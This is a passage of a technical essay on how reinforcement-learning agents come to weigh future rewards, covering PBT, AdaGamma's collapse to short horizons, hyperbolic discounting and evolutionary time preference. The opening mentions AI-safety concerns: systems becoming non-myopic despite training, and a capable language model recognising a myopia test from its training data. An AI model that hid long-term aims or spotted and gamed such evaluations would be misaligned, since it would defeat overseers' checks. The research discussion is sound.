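Manual tuning might have a similar but weaker effect. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how AI systems could come to act for the long term, suggests that engineers who adjust a training process and keep the best results are also running an outer loop. It leaves open whether they compare enough systems for this to matter. In the prisoner's dilemma it probably would not matter, because agents trained without PBT almost never ended up cooperating, so engineers would have few or no cooperators to select.

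These possibilities matter for AI safety because some proposals rely on a system not caring about anything beyond its current task. *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines an episode as the period over which training directly pushes a system to perform well, and warns that this may differ from the obvious unit, such as one game of chess. In the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0, that period is a single step under REINFORCE alone, but PBT can make it longer.

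Later work has discussed the result more than it has tested it. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has published code to replicate parts of the prisoner's dilemma experiment. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by one of the original researchers, proposes trying the same game on language models. If the prompt gives the model its goal, a model that cooperates may only be imitating far-sighted people in its training text. The proposal describes fine-tuning the model on the game with γ = 0 as more straightforward, and cooperation after that as a serious warning. Even then, a capable model might recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data.

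## Discounts that vary by state, and the collapse to short horizons

Krueger and colleagues' agents acted for later reward even though their γ was 0. A learned discount can cause the opposite problem by falling to the lowest value its designers allow, even in a task that needs foresight. This happened when Wang and colleagues learned a separate γ for each state by reducing the agent's own prediction error. A different training criterion prevented the collapse but made the learned horizons depend on another discount factor.

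The argument for giving each state its own γ is that the future is easier to estimate from some states than from others. A robot in mid-stride can rely more on its estimate of the next state's value than a robot that is about to fall. Yoshida and colleagues evolved such discounts in 2013. Wang and colleagues' method, AdaGamma, trains a small neural network to produce them while the agent learns.

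### How a lower γ shrinks the error

An agent that bootstraps after one step has the prediction error

δ = r + γ(s)v(s′) − v(s)

where s′ is the next state and v is the agent's value estimate. The agent learns v by making δ² small, and it seems natural to learn γ(s) in the same way. But γ(s) is part of the target, r + γ(s)v(s′), so lowering it changes what the agent has to predict. At γ = 0 the target is just the next reward, and no uncertainty about later states can affect it.

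Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step, γ is 0.98 and the current state is worth 50 points. The next state is worth 40 or 60 with equal chance. The average squared error between the current state's value and its one-step target (the reward plus γ times the next state's value) is 96. Lowering γ to 0.942 reduces the error to 92, because the target becomes less variable, though slightly too low on average. When the agent relearns its values under the new γ, they shrink to about 17 points. If the next state's value still varies by 20% either way, the γ with the smallest error is now 0.906, and after another round it is 0.871. Each round divides γ by 1.04, so γ keeps falling unless it has a lower bound.

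Xu and colleagues prevented this shortcut in the chain of signal and noise by comparing predictions with an undiscounted return, which the learned discounts could not change.

### AdaGamma's criterion

AdaGamma keeps the discount within a fixed range:

γ(s) = γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) × σ(g(s))

Here g(s) is the network's output, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues generally set the limits to 0.9 and 0.999, which correspond to horizons of 10 and 1,000 steps. The agent bootstraps with γ(s) in place of a fixed γ.

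To train the network, AdaGamma compares the one-step target with a return over five steps:

loss = [r₁ + γ(s)v(s₁) − G]²

G = r₁ + γ′r₂ + γ′²r₃ + γ′³r₄ + γ′⁴r₅ + γ′⁵v(s₅)

The reference discount γ′ is the same for all states. While the program adjusts γ(s), it holds G and the value estimates fixed, so lowering γ(s) no longer makes the comparison easier by changing both sides. In the example above, the first adjustment would still lower γ from 0.98 to 0.942. But once the values shrank, G would be too large for such a low γ to match, because G is still discounted at 0.98. If the variation in the next state's value were unrelated to G, γ would settle at about 0.972 under gradual updates.

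Wang and colleagues add three small penalties to the loss. One pulls γ(s) towards a set value, another discourages differences in γ(s) between states, and a third discourages values near the edges of its range.

They compared the two criteria on a navigation task that rewards a simulated robot for progress and penalises it for unsafe behaviour. The agents used SAC, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots, and trained for 300,000 steps with each of five random seeds. In these runs γ′ stayed at 0.98. They then measured γ(s) in 2,048 states.

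| Training criterion for γ(s) | Penalties | Mean γ | Standard deviation across states | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own squared prediction error | Yes | 0.911 | 0.0014 | 26.35 |
| Own squared prediction error | No | 0.900 | 0.0000 | 26.09 |
| Match to five-step return | Yes | 0.971 | 0.0216 | 27.17 |

With the prediction-error criterion, γ was nearly the same in every state and gave a horizon of about 11 steps. Without the penalties, γ fell to its lower limit in every state. With the five-step criterion, the average γ gave a horizon of about 34 steps, and γ varied about 15 times as much between states. Removing the penalties from that version left the variation almost unchanged, at 0.0238, so the five-step return prevented the collapse, rather than the penalties.

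The collapse did the agent little harm here because the task is easy. In longer runs, an agent with a fixed γ of 0.9 scored 27.13, close to the 27.82 that Wang and colleagues report for 0.99.

### Why held-out data did not help

Wang and colleagues also tried a common remedy for a learner that exploits its own training error, which is to test it on held-out data. They split each batch of experience in half, updated the value estimates on one half, and trained γ(s) to reduce the squared prediction error on the other. The mean γ was 0.9000 in all three environments they report.

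Held-out data can expose a prediction that fits only chance events in the training sample. It can't correct for a target that has become easier, because a lower γ removes the uncertain future from both the training and held-out data. Cross-validation worked for Jiang and colleagues because they scored each candidate's policy at a fixed γ_eval, so changing the candidate didn't change the scoring standard.

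The collapse was costly on Humanoid, the simulated two-legged robot. The table compares AdaGamma and the cross-validated version with SAC agents that kept a fixed γ. (Ant is the four-legged robot.)

| Agent | Mean γ on Humanoid | Humanoid score | Mean γ on Ant | Ant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.9 | 724 | 0.9 | 1,223 |
| Fixed | 0.95 | 3,280 | 0.95 | 3,237 |
| Fixed | 0.97 | 6,185 | 0.97 | 3,602 |
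| Fixed | 0.98 | 6,346 | 0.98 | 3,761 |
| Fixed | 0.99 | 5,371 | 0.99 | 3,101 |
| Fixed | 0.999 | 5,576 | 0.999 | 918 |
| Cross-validated | 0.9000 | 616 | 0.9000 | 1,399 |
| AdaGamma | 0.9860 | 6,908 | 0.9733 | 4,130 |

The cross-validated agent did about as badly on Humanoid as the agent with γ fixed at 0.9, so its short horizon is enough to explain its score.

On Humanoid, AdaGamma scores 1,537 points more than an agent with the usual fixed γ of 0.99. An agent with γ fixed at 0.98 closes nearly two-thirds of that gap, so much of the gain comes from a shorter horizon overall. The rest may come from varying γ by state, since an agent with γ fixed at AdaGamma's mean of 0.986 scored only 5,830.

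### The reference, the range and the seeds

The reference discount γ′ strongly influences what AdaGamma learns. In the collapse test, with γ′ fixed at 0.98, the mean γ was 0.971. In the main experiments, γ′ also started at 0.98, but after a warm-up the program moved it a tenth of the way towards the current mean of γ(s) every five episodes. On the same navigation task, the mean γ then reached 0.9989, a horizon of about 900 steps, compared with 34 in the collapse test. The main runs also lasted longer, a million steps, so the moving reference may not account for the whole difference.

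If the reference discount γ′ can move, it no longer keeps the learned discount γ(s) from drifting. When every step earns 1 point and the value estimates are accurate, γ(s) matches the five-step return if it equals γ′, whatever γ′ is. Errors in the estimates can then move both discounts up or down together. At γ′ = 0.98, value estimates that are 20% too low raise the best γ(s) to 0.999. This may partly explain the navigation result, since SAC bootstraps from the lower of two value estimates and may often underestimate values.

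Both limits of the permitted range matter. The discount fell until it reached the floor of 0.9, and nothing in the prediction-error criterion suggests that 0.9 suited any of the tasks. When Wang and colleagues combined AdaGamma with PPO, another standard algorithm, its mean discount on Ant was 0.9990, the ceiling. With SAC it was 0.9733. The horizon for the same robot was about 1,000 steps with PPO and 37 with SAC.

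The paper's list of settings gives the range for Ant as 0.97 to 0.999, but the cross-validated mean of 0.9000 falls below that, so the range is in doubt. If AdaGamma's minimum was 0.97, its mean of 0.9733 was close to it.

Five seeds are enough to establish the collapse in the navigation task, because the difference between the two criteria is many times larger than the variation between seeds. But five seeds are too few to settle some of the score comparisons. On Ant, AdaGamma beat 0.975, the best fixed discount in a finer search, by 351 points, but its scores had a standard deviation of 1,155. On Humanoid, the reported standard deviations are around 20 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

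Wang and colleagues also tested AdaGamma on coupon recommendations at JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company. They divided about a million users between AdaGamma and ordinary SAC for four weeks. AdaGamma increased orders per user more than SAC did, although both groups received almost the same overall level of discounts on their purchases. The test had no group with a better-tuned fixed γ, so it does not show how much varying γ by state contributed.

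### Closing in from both ends

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Discount Factor for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks with Uncertainty*, describe a rule that adjusts one γ for the whole task. It starts with a low discount of 0.5 and a high one of 0.99, each with its own value estimates. The agent's policy learns under the low one. At each adjustment, the program calculates the average advantage for both, which is the return minus the value the agent had predicted:

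- If the low discount has the smaller advantage, the program raises it.
- If the high discount has the smaller advantage, the program lowers it.
- When the two meet, γ stays fixed for the rest of training.

Kim and colleagues reason that a return below the prediction suggests overestimation, which is more likely when γ is high and the future is uncertain. Their method adjusts γ in smaller steps when the prediction error is changing quickly.

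The rule was tested on Tetris and on a simulated robot arm that must reach a target without colliding with anything. In one version of the arm task, the episode ends when the arm reaches the target. In the other, a new target appears at random each time the arm reaches one, until the arm collides. Both versions have noisy movements and random rewards.

| Task | Selected γ | Score with selected γ | Best fixed γ tested | Score with best fixed γ | Score with γ raised by schedule |
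|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris (lines cleared) | 0.72 | 139 | 0.7 | 98 | 30 |
| Arm, one target (success rate) | 0.98 | 88.5% | 0.98 | 88.8% | 89.2% |
| Arm, repeated targets (paths completed) | 0.76 | 288 | 0.75 | 232 | 195 |

The rule found nearly the same γ as a manual search in all three tasks. In two of them the horizon was only about four steps, and a schedule that always ends near 0.99 did much worse. The selected value alone can't explain the gain in Tetris, because a fixed γ of 0.7 has almost the same horizon. Elfwing and colleagues' Tetris populations ended with horizons of around 100 steps, so a short horizon is not inherent to the game, although the boards and learning algorithms differed between the two studies.

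It is less clear why the rule works. If an agent's value estimates are accurate, its average advantage is zero at any γ, however well or badly it plays. A difference between the two averages therefore reflects errors in the estimates, which can arise when they lag behind an improving policy. Returns at 0.99 are also on a much larger scale than returns at 0.5, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Because the low discount can only rise and the high one can only fall, the rule cannot undo an early mistake.

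Wang and colleagues compared AdaGamma with a rule that was inspired by this one but works quite differently. The rule lowers γ in states where two value estimates disagree. On Humanoid, it scored 6,606, higher than any fixed γ they tried but lower than AdaGamma.

### The best horizon in different tasks

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, by Samiei, Precup and Masset, measures how the best horizon depends on where the rewards are. The agent collects 40 items worth 1 point each, arranged in two clusters on a grid. The researchers varied how tight the clusters were and trained agents with γ = 1 and with nine discount factors whose horizons doubled from 2 steps to 512. The best horizon was about 16 steps for the five tightest arrangements and about 32 for the five loosest. They tested no horizons between 16 and 32, so the actual change could have been smaller or larger than a doubling.

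Reducing the number of items per cluster from 20 to 2 also favoured longer horizons, especially when the items were widely scattered. In both cases the agent had to travel further between rewards.

Samiei and colleagues then compared three tasks:

- **Foraging.** The agent has 5,000 steps to collect 40 scattered items. Horizons of 16 and 32 steps did best.
- **Goal reaching.** A goal is worth 40 points, and each of 40 lava cells costs 0.1. Any horizon from 32 to 512 steps worked well.
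- **Four Rooms.** A jackpot worth 36 points disappears after 2,116 steps, and eight smaller rewards add up to 4 points. A horizon of 128 steps did best, with 32 and 64 close behind.

A horizon of 32 steps was best or nearly best in all three, so one well-chosen fixed γ would have been a strong baseline. In Four Rooms, an agent with a poorly chosen horizon could also earn most of the 40 points, provided it reached the jackpot in time.

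### A mixture judged without a discount

To choose among horizons automatically, Samiei and colleagues trained one set of action values for each discount factor and combined them:

Q_mix(s, a) = w₁(s)Q₁(s, a) + w₂(s)Q₂(s, a) + …

The weights add up to 1, and a small network sets them for each state. Each Qᵢ keeps learning under its own γ, so the weights affect which action the agent takes but not the individual targets. The network adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error

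δ² = [r + Q_mix(s′, a′) − Q_mix(s, a)]²

in which the first two terms are the target, averaged over the possible next actions a′. No γ multiplies the value of the next state, so the weights cannot reduce the error by discounting the future in the target.

The undiscounted target, however, favours longer horizons. If Qᵢ is accurate for its own γ, it falls short of the target by (1−γ) times the next state's value. When rewards are positive, the network therefore shifts weight towards the larger estimates, which usually come from the longer horizons. For a goal worth 40 points and 100 steps away, the estimate is about 18 points at a horizon of 128 steps and almost zero at a horizon of 2. With perfect estimates, the weights would tend to move towards γ = 1 even if a shorter horizon earned more reward. In practice, long-horizon estimates are hard to learn, and their errors also affect the choice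 of horizon.

The agents trained on each task for 4,000 episodes before moving to the next. In foraging, the mixture put most of its weight on horizons of 2 to 32 steps, all of which did well. In goal reaching, two runs favoured horizons outside the effective range. In Four Rooms, only four of the nine runs that Samiei and colleagues describe favoured horizons between 32 and 128 steps.

Even the other five runs learned to collect the jackpot, including some in which an agent with the same single discount factor failed. The mixture may therefore help in a way that isn't apparent from its largest weight. The runs collected the small rewards less consistently, which Samiei and colleagues think may partly reflect the poor choices of horizon. The researchers also helped the agents at each change of task by resetting their exploration and giving them a learning rate tuned for the new task.

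Samiei and colleagues offer a proof that reducing the undiscounted error selects the horizon with the highest reward. But they assume that this horizon also has the smallest undiscounted error, which is the point in doubt.

Whether a mixture's average γ rises or falls can depend on the signal that controls its weights. In Albelaihi and Altahhan's mountain-car experiment, the average rose when the weights followed how clearly one action looked best, but fell from 0.796 to 0.787 when they followed the disagreement between the learners. Episodes averaged 204 steps with the first signal and 206 with the second, so the direction made almost no difference to performance.

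### When the smaller error belongs to the worse prediction

A criterion based on accuracy can select the wrong prediction even when γ is the same for all candidates. *What's a good prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) gives an example with two predictors of a signal that switches on and off. One rises shortly before the signal switches on. The other repeats the signal's last value, so it always reacts too late, but it has the smaller total error. If the signal stood for a collision, this second predictor would never give the agent time to avoid one.

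Kearney and colleagues found the same problem in *Minecraft*, where an agent learned to predict whether it could touch a wall by reaching out. One predictor used 100 pixels of the agent's view. The other had a single input that never changed, so it could only reflect whether the agent had recently touched something. Over 250,000 steps, the second predictor built up less error on a standard measure, which counts only the error that a predictor could remove with the inputs it has. They then used each predictor to teach the agent what it would touch after turning left or right. The predictions that relied on the second predictor were badly wrong.

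Choosing γ for prediction accuracy and choosing it for reward can give opposite results, as in the Atari game *Skiing*. An agent with γ = 0 can correctly predict zero reward at every step before the final penalty without learning anything about how to ski. A criterion based on prediction error would rate that γ highly, whereas Agent57's bandit, which compared final scores, soon settled on a high γ.

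## How natural selection sets time preference, and how far the parallel holds

Natural selection also shapes how animals weigh early rewards against late ones, but no person writes its criterion, as someone did for nearly every outer loop described so far. The basic theory predicts that an animal should discount future births at a rate equal to its population's growth rate plus its own death rate. Part of this reasoning carries over to reinforcement learning, but a game score does not favour early points the way a growing population favours early births. An agent that already faces the risk of termination during training may also need no extra discount for it.

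### Births in a growing population

This year's newborns have mothers of many ages. Let m(x) be the number of daughters a female has per year at age x, and l(x) the chance that a newborn reaches that age. Mothers aged x today were themselves newborns x years ago. If the population grows at a steady rate r, there were only e^(−rx) times as many newborns then as now. Adding up the births to mothers of every age and dividing by this year's total gives the Euler–Lotka equation:

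1 = e^(−r)l(1)m(1) + e^(−2r)l(2)m(2) + e^(−3r)l(3)m(3) + …

A birth at age x therefore counts in proportion to l(x)e^(−rx). If the death rate is a constant μ, then l(x) = e^(−μx) and the weight becomes e^(−(r+μ)x). This is exponential discounting at the rate r + μ, with γ = e^(−(r+μ)) per year.

In a population with 1% annual growth and 2% annual mortality, a birth ten years from now has a weight of e^(−0.3), or about 0.74, relative to a birth now. A female gains by giving up one birth now only if she can expect more than 1.35 births ten years later if she survives. Her γ is 0.970 per year, which gives an effective horizon of 34 years.

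*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives this derivation and traces it to *The Evolution of Intertemporal Preferences* (Samuelson and Robson, 2007). For any pattern of births and deaths, only one r satisfies the equation. A type of animal whose choices would push the sum above 1 at the current r must have a higher r, and it eventually outnumbers the others. Selection therefore favours choices that maximise the discounted sum, and the animals do not have to calculate anything. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) reaches the same discount rate when each individual's risks are independent of everyone else's. It assumes that people inherited preferences for food, shelter and status because those preferences once led to more offspring.

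The death rate is the more familiar part of the sum, but population growth matters even if nobody dies early. Suppose one type has two offspring at age one, another has three at age two, and both die right after breeding. After 20 years, one founder of the first type has about a million living descendants, and one founder of the second has about 59,000. The first type grows faster, despite having fewer offspring per parent, because its offspring start breeding sooner.

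Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, use the result to derive a timing rule, which is to wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate. In their model of a human-like life, with the population growing at about 1.8% a year, fertility peaks at age 27.2. A given percentage increase in fertility raises population growth most at a slightly earlier age, 26.4.

### When a higher death rate changes nothing

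In this model, greater danger need not make animals less patient. If mortality rises from 2% to 3% at every age and births stay the same, population growth falls from 1% to zero, and the discount rate stays at 3%. Robson and Samuelson point out that the two changes cancel. An animal that delays a birth is more likely to die before reproducing, but the population it competes with is growing more slowly. Tannira and Bettencourt show that the cancellation is exact when the extra risk is the same at all ages.

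According to the same equation, extra deaths among newborns even make adults more patient, because these deaths slow population growth without making it riskier for an adult to wait.

Over very long periods, however, population growth cannot offset every change in mortality. Robson and Robalino argue that the average growth rate of an ancestral population must have been close to zero, because any other rate would have led to extinction or impossibly large numbers. Higher mortality must then have come with higher fertility, and the discount rate equals the death rate. In a version of their model with three adult ages, a population with 90% survival per period stays constant if each adult has 0.41 offspring per period. With 50% survival, each adult needs 1.14. The evolved discount factor is 0.9 per period in the first population and 0.5 in the second.

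There is some evidence of such a response in people. Robson and Samuelson cite a study by Wilson and Daly which found that women in Chicago neighbourhoods with higher mortality tended to have children earlier. This fits the prediction, but the neighbourhoods also differed in many other ways.

### Risks that the whole population shares

The basic theory predicts more patience than people usually show. Robson and Samuelson cite annual death rates among hunter-gatherers of about 1% at age ten and 4% at age sixty, and long-run population growth near zero. Some estimates of modern people's discount rates are as high as 12% to 20% a year. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times smaller than those observed in humans and animals.

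Shared risks could explain part of the gap. Suppose an animal that survives the year has 2.5 offspring and then dies, and the average chance of survival is 50%. If each animal's survival is independent, the population grows by 25% a year. Suppose instead that 80% survive in half of all years and only 20% survive in the other half. The population doubles in a good year and halves in a bad one, so it does not grow in the long run, although average survival is still 50%.

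Robson and Samuelson prove that swings in survival shared across the population leave the evolved discount rate unchanged if they affect all ages equally. A bad year removes the same fraction of the descendants of early and late births, so it does not change the trade-off between them. But it lowers the population's actual growth, so the discount rate exceeds the sum of actual growth and average mortality.

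Robson and Robalino give a numerical example. If women had 0.15 daughters a year from age 15 to 45 and nobody died before 45, the population would grow by about 5.5% a year. Ordinary deaths of 2% a year reduce that to 3.5%. Adding a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that only 3% of people survive reduces long-run growth to zero. The average death rate is about 3%, but the evolved discount rate is 5.5%, because anyone who delays a birth during the long stretches between catastrophes still misses 3.5% growth a year.

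Robson and Robalino cite a genetic study which estimated that the population of modern humans' ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. The population then stayed small for about 100,000 years, which does not match a model of separate, one-year disasters. A rate of 5.5% is also still well below 12% to 20%. Robson and Robalino suspect many laboratory estimates are too high.

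If bad years affect different ages separately, discount rates can also vary over a lifetime. Robson and Samuelson describe plausible conditions under which discount rates fall with age. An animal with such rates would not regret its earlier plans, because the rate depends on its age, not on how far away the reward is.

### Discounting an unknown risk

People and animals also often give up a lot to avoid a short wait now, but much less to avoid the same wait in the distant future. Peter Sozou offered an explanation in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998). The hazard rate is the risk, per unit of time, of losing a future reward. Death can cause such a loss, and *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* also mentions rivals that raid an animal's food store and debtors who default on a loan.

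If the hazard rate is a known constant λ, a reward t steps away has a probability of e^(−λt) of still being there. That is ordinary discounting with γ = e^(−λ). If the rate is uncertain, the animal should average this probability over all the rates it considers possible. Sozou showed that when the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are the most likely, the average is

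1 / (1 + kt)

This is hyperbolic discounting. With an average hazard rate of 0.05, the weights are:

| Delay (steps) | Known hazard rate | Uncertain hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.667 |
| 50 | 0.082 | 0.286 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.167 |

One more step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.952 at the start but by 0.992 after 100 steps, because a reward that has lasted 100 steps was probably never at much risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* derives a more general formula, 1/(1 + t/β)^α, for when beliefs about the risk follow a gamma distribution.

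Setting α to 1 in that 2022 paper's formula gives Sozou's curve. Tannira and Bettencourt note that the formula approaches ordinary exponential discounting as the belief narrows towards a single rate.

Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its choice. With k = 0.05, 12 points after 110 steps are worth 1.85 now, and 10 points after 100 steps are worth 1.67, so the agent plans to wait for the 12. If it applies the same curve again after 100 steps, the 12 points are worth only 8, and it takes the 10 points immediately. But surviving 100 steps is evidence that the risk is low. An agent that updates its belief lowers its expected hazard rate from 0.05 to about 0.008, values the 12 points at 11.1, and keeps to its plan. Sozou's argument therefore explains why a delay matters less when it is further away, but the agent reverses its choice only if it fails to learn from its own survival.

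Robson and Samuelson object to Sozou's assumption that evolution maximizes total undiscounted consumption. In their model, animals discount the future even without uncertainty, because the population is growing. Sozou's assumption is correct, though, for an artificial agent that people judge by its undiscounted score.

### Hyperbolic discounting in agents

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, by Fedus and colleagues, tested the theory in a small task called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one path. The first path takes 1 step and gives 1 point, the second takes 4 steps and gives 2, the third takes 9 steps and gives 3, and so on. The agent learned with no risk of dying. In the evaluation, each episode had its own hidden hazard rate, 0.05 on average, and the agent could die before reaching the reward.

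A hyperbolic curve is a weighted average of exponential ones, so the agent learned values for many discount factors and combined them. Its estimates had an average squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for any single γ tested. When the hidden rates came from a uniform distribution instead of the one the agent assumed, its advantage nearly disappeared, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

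That single γ of 0.975 was still enough to choose one of the two best paths, the fourth and fifth, which are each worth 2.22 points on average. Setting γ from the average hazard rate alone would give 0.951, and the agent would then pick the third path, worth 2.07. When the risk is uncertain, the best horizon is therefore longer than the average risk implies, here about 40 steps instead of 20.

On Atari, Fedus and colleagues credited their agent's gains over Rainbow to learning over many horizons, not to hyperbolic discounting. This did not surprise them, because Atari games contain little of the uncertain danger that the theory requires. Learning over many horizons also helped another agent, C51, in 9 of 10 games. Combining it with Rainbow's method of choosing which past experiences to relearn from worked less well and lowered scores in 4 of 10 games.

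Games with new levels may be a fairer test. *Hyperbolically Discounted Advantage Estimation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Nafi, Ali and Hsu, 2022) used Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels a program generates. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game, then played unseen levels, where episode lengths varied greatly. Hyperbolic discounting improved scores by up to 200% over the standard PPO algorithm, and the agents did well on more than half of the games. But the hyperbolic agent also learned five horizons at once, and Nafi and colleagues did not test that change separately.

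*Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning* (Ali, 2023) studies such games with a different type of agent. Learning many horizons was not enough by itself, and the discounting the agent used to choose actions also affected performance. This differs from the Atari result and suggests that hyperbolic discounting may matter more when the agent cannot know how risky the next level will be. People chose the discount curve in all these studies, so none shows that selection would produce it.

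### Matching the parts

The biological theory and the outer loops have corresponding parts:

| Natural selection | Outer loop |
|---|---|
| Fitness | Outer criterion |
| Death | End of an episode, or replacement by a copy of another agent |
| Generation time | Selection interval |
| Genes | Inherited settings and, in population-based training (PBT), network weights |

**Fitness and the outer criterion.** In the Euler–Lotka equation, fitness is a growth rate, so it depends on both the number and timing of births. A whole-game score depends only on the number of points. Under such a score, three offspring at age two would rank above two at age one, even though the two earlier births give a higher growth rate. The closest biological match to a game score is fitness in a population that has stopped growing and whose adults rarely die, because a birth then counts almost equally at any age.

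PBT favours agents that succeed early in training. It copies the agents that lead at the first check and may copy those copies at the next, so an early lead compounds as early births do. Greedy selection can therefore eliminate agents that would have done better later in training. This does not lead agents to prefer early points within a game.

Like death, the end of an episode stops the rewards, but the agent keeps its network and starts again. Replacement in PBT is more like death because it erases what the agent has learned. But an agent's return doesn't include the risk of replacement, so the inner loop doesn't train it to favor earlier rewards because of that risk. Replacement also depends on rank, so if a change in the game halves every agent's score, the same agents survive, much as a shared catastrophe leaves the trade-off between early and late births unchanged.

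**Generation time and the selection interval.** Animals can benefit from breeding sooner, which shortens their generation time. In PBT, the designers set the selection interval for every agent, so none can reproduce early. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated animals had no breeding schedule, so early births could compound, but γ did not evolve in that simulation.

Robson and Robalino explain why natural selection would shape preferences and leave other decisions to the individual. Suppose one option gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise one, while another gives two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one. An animal that tries each option once, and chooses at random after a tie, settles on the worse option a third of the time. An inherited preference for the better option avoids this mistake because it reflects the results of many ancestors. The individual can still learn local facts,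 such as where to find food. Similarly, the outer loop chooses settings such as the discount factor, and the inner loop learns the agent's weights.

Unlike animals, agents in PBT also inherit what their ancestors learned. An animal's discount rate therefore has to work from birth in every generation.

The parallel is weakest for meta-gradients, where the agent's γ tends towards a reference discount that a designer chose. Tannira and Bettencourt draw the same contrast between the two fields: the discount rate is a setting in reinforcement learning, while life-history theory derives it from births and deaths. AdaGamma lets the reference move, but the difference remains because the reference can then drift along with the learned discounts. In the Euler–Lotka equation, births and deaths determine the discount rate r, so it cannot drift in this way.

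The biological derivation also ignores the difficulty of learning, because it assumes that animals make the best choices given their discount rate. Artificial agents often do better with a short horizon because distant rewards are hard to estimate, so a low selected γ does not show that an agent has adapted to a high risk of termination.

### Does a higher risk of termination favour a lower γ?

One testable prediction of the analogy is that agents facing a higher risk of termination should end up with a lower γ. When the risk is known and constant and the criterion is undiscounted, the best γ is the probability of surviving one more step, as Fedus and colleagues note. The prediction is firmer for these agents than for animals because a game score has no population growth to offset the risk.

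The parallel depends, however, on whether the agent faces the risk of termination during training. A constant risk of termination already acts as a discount, as *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of ending the episode and a reward lies 50 steps ahead. An agent that trains under this risk with γ = 1 reaches the reward in only 36% of attempts, and its value estimate already reflects that. Lowering γ to 0.98 would reduce the reward's weight to 13%, counting the same risk twice. An outer loop should therefore lower γ only if the agent trains without the risk but is evaluated with it.

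Pathworld met that condition. Without danger, the longest path gives the most reward, so an agent should not discount. When danger was added, an agent with γ = 0.975 chose an optimal path. This agrees with the prediction, but the experiment used hand-chosen values of γ and did not compare environments with different average risks.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) builds the prediction into the agent. The chance of termination depends on costs that build up during an episode. The agent estimates that chance from experience and discounts by one minus the estimate, so its discount factor falls as termination becomes more likely. This significantly improved performance. Ali similarly proposes estimating an environment's hazard rate with statistical methods for survival data and setting γ to match. In both cases a formula sets the discount, so they show at most that a lower γ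 can be useful under risk, not that selection would find it.

The prediction can also reverse when agents can avoid the danger. Suppose a shortcut earns 5 points but has a 50% chance of ending a game in which the agent would otherwise earn 1 point per step for another 100 steps. At γ = 0.8, those later points are worth about 5, so the shortcut loses only 2.5 of them on average and the agent takes it. At γ = 0.99, they are worth about 63, so the agent refuses. If the chance of ending the game were only 2%, both agents would rightly take the shortcut. In this example, greater danger makes the longer horizon more valuable. A single γ cannot represent risks that depend on what the agent does, a problem also raised in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*.

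A direct test would let an outer loop choose γ in several copies of one task that differ only in an unavoidable risk of termination. In half of the copies, the risk would apply during both training and evaluation, and in the other half only during evaluation. The biological argument predicts that γ will fall as the risk rises if the risk applies only during evaluation, but not if it also applies during training. If γ fell even when the risk applied during training, the likely cause would be learning, because agents whose episodes end early get less experience of late rewards.
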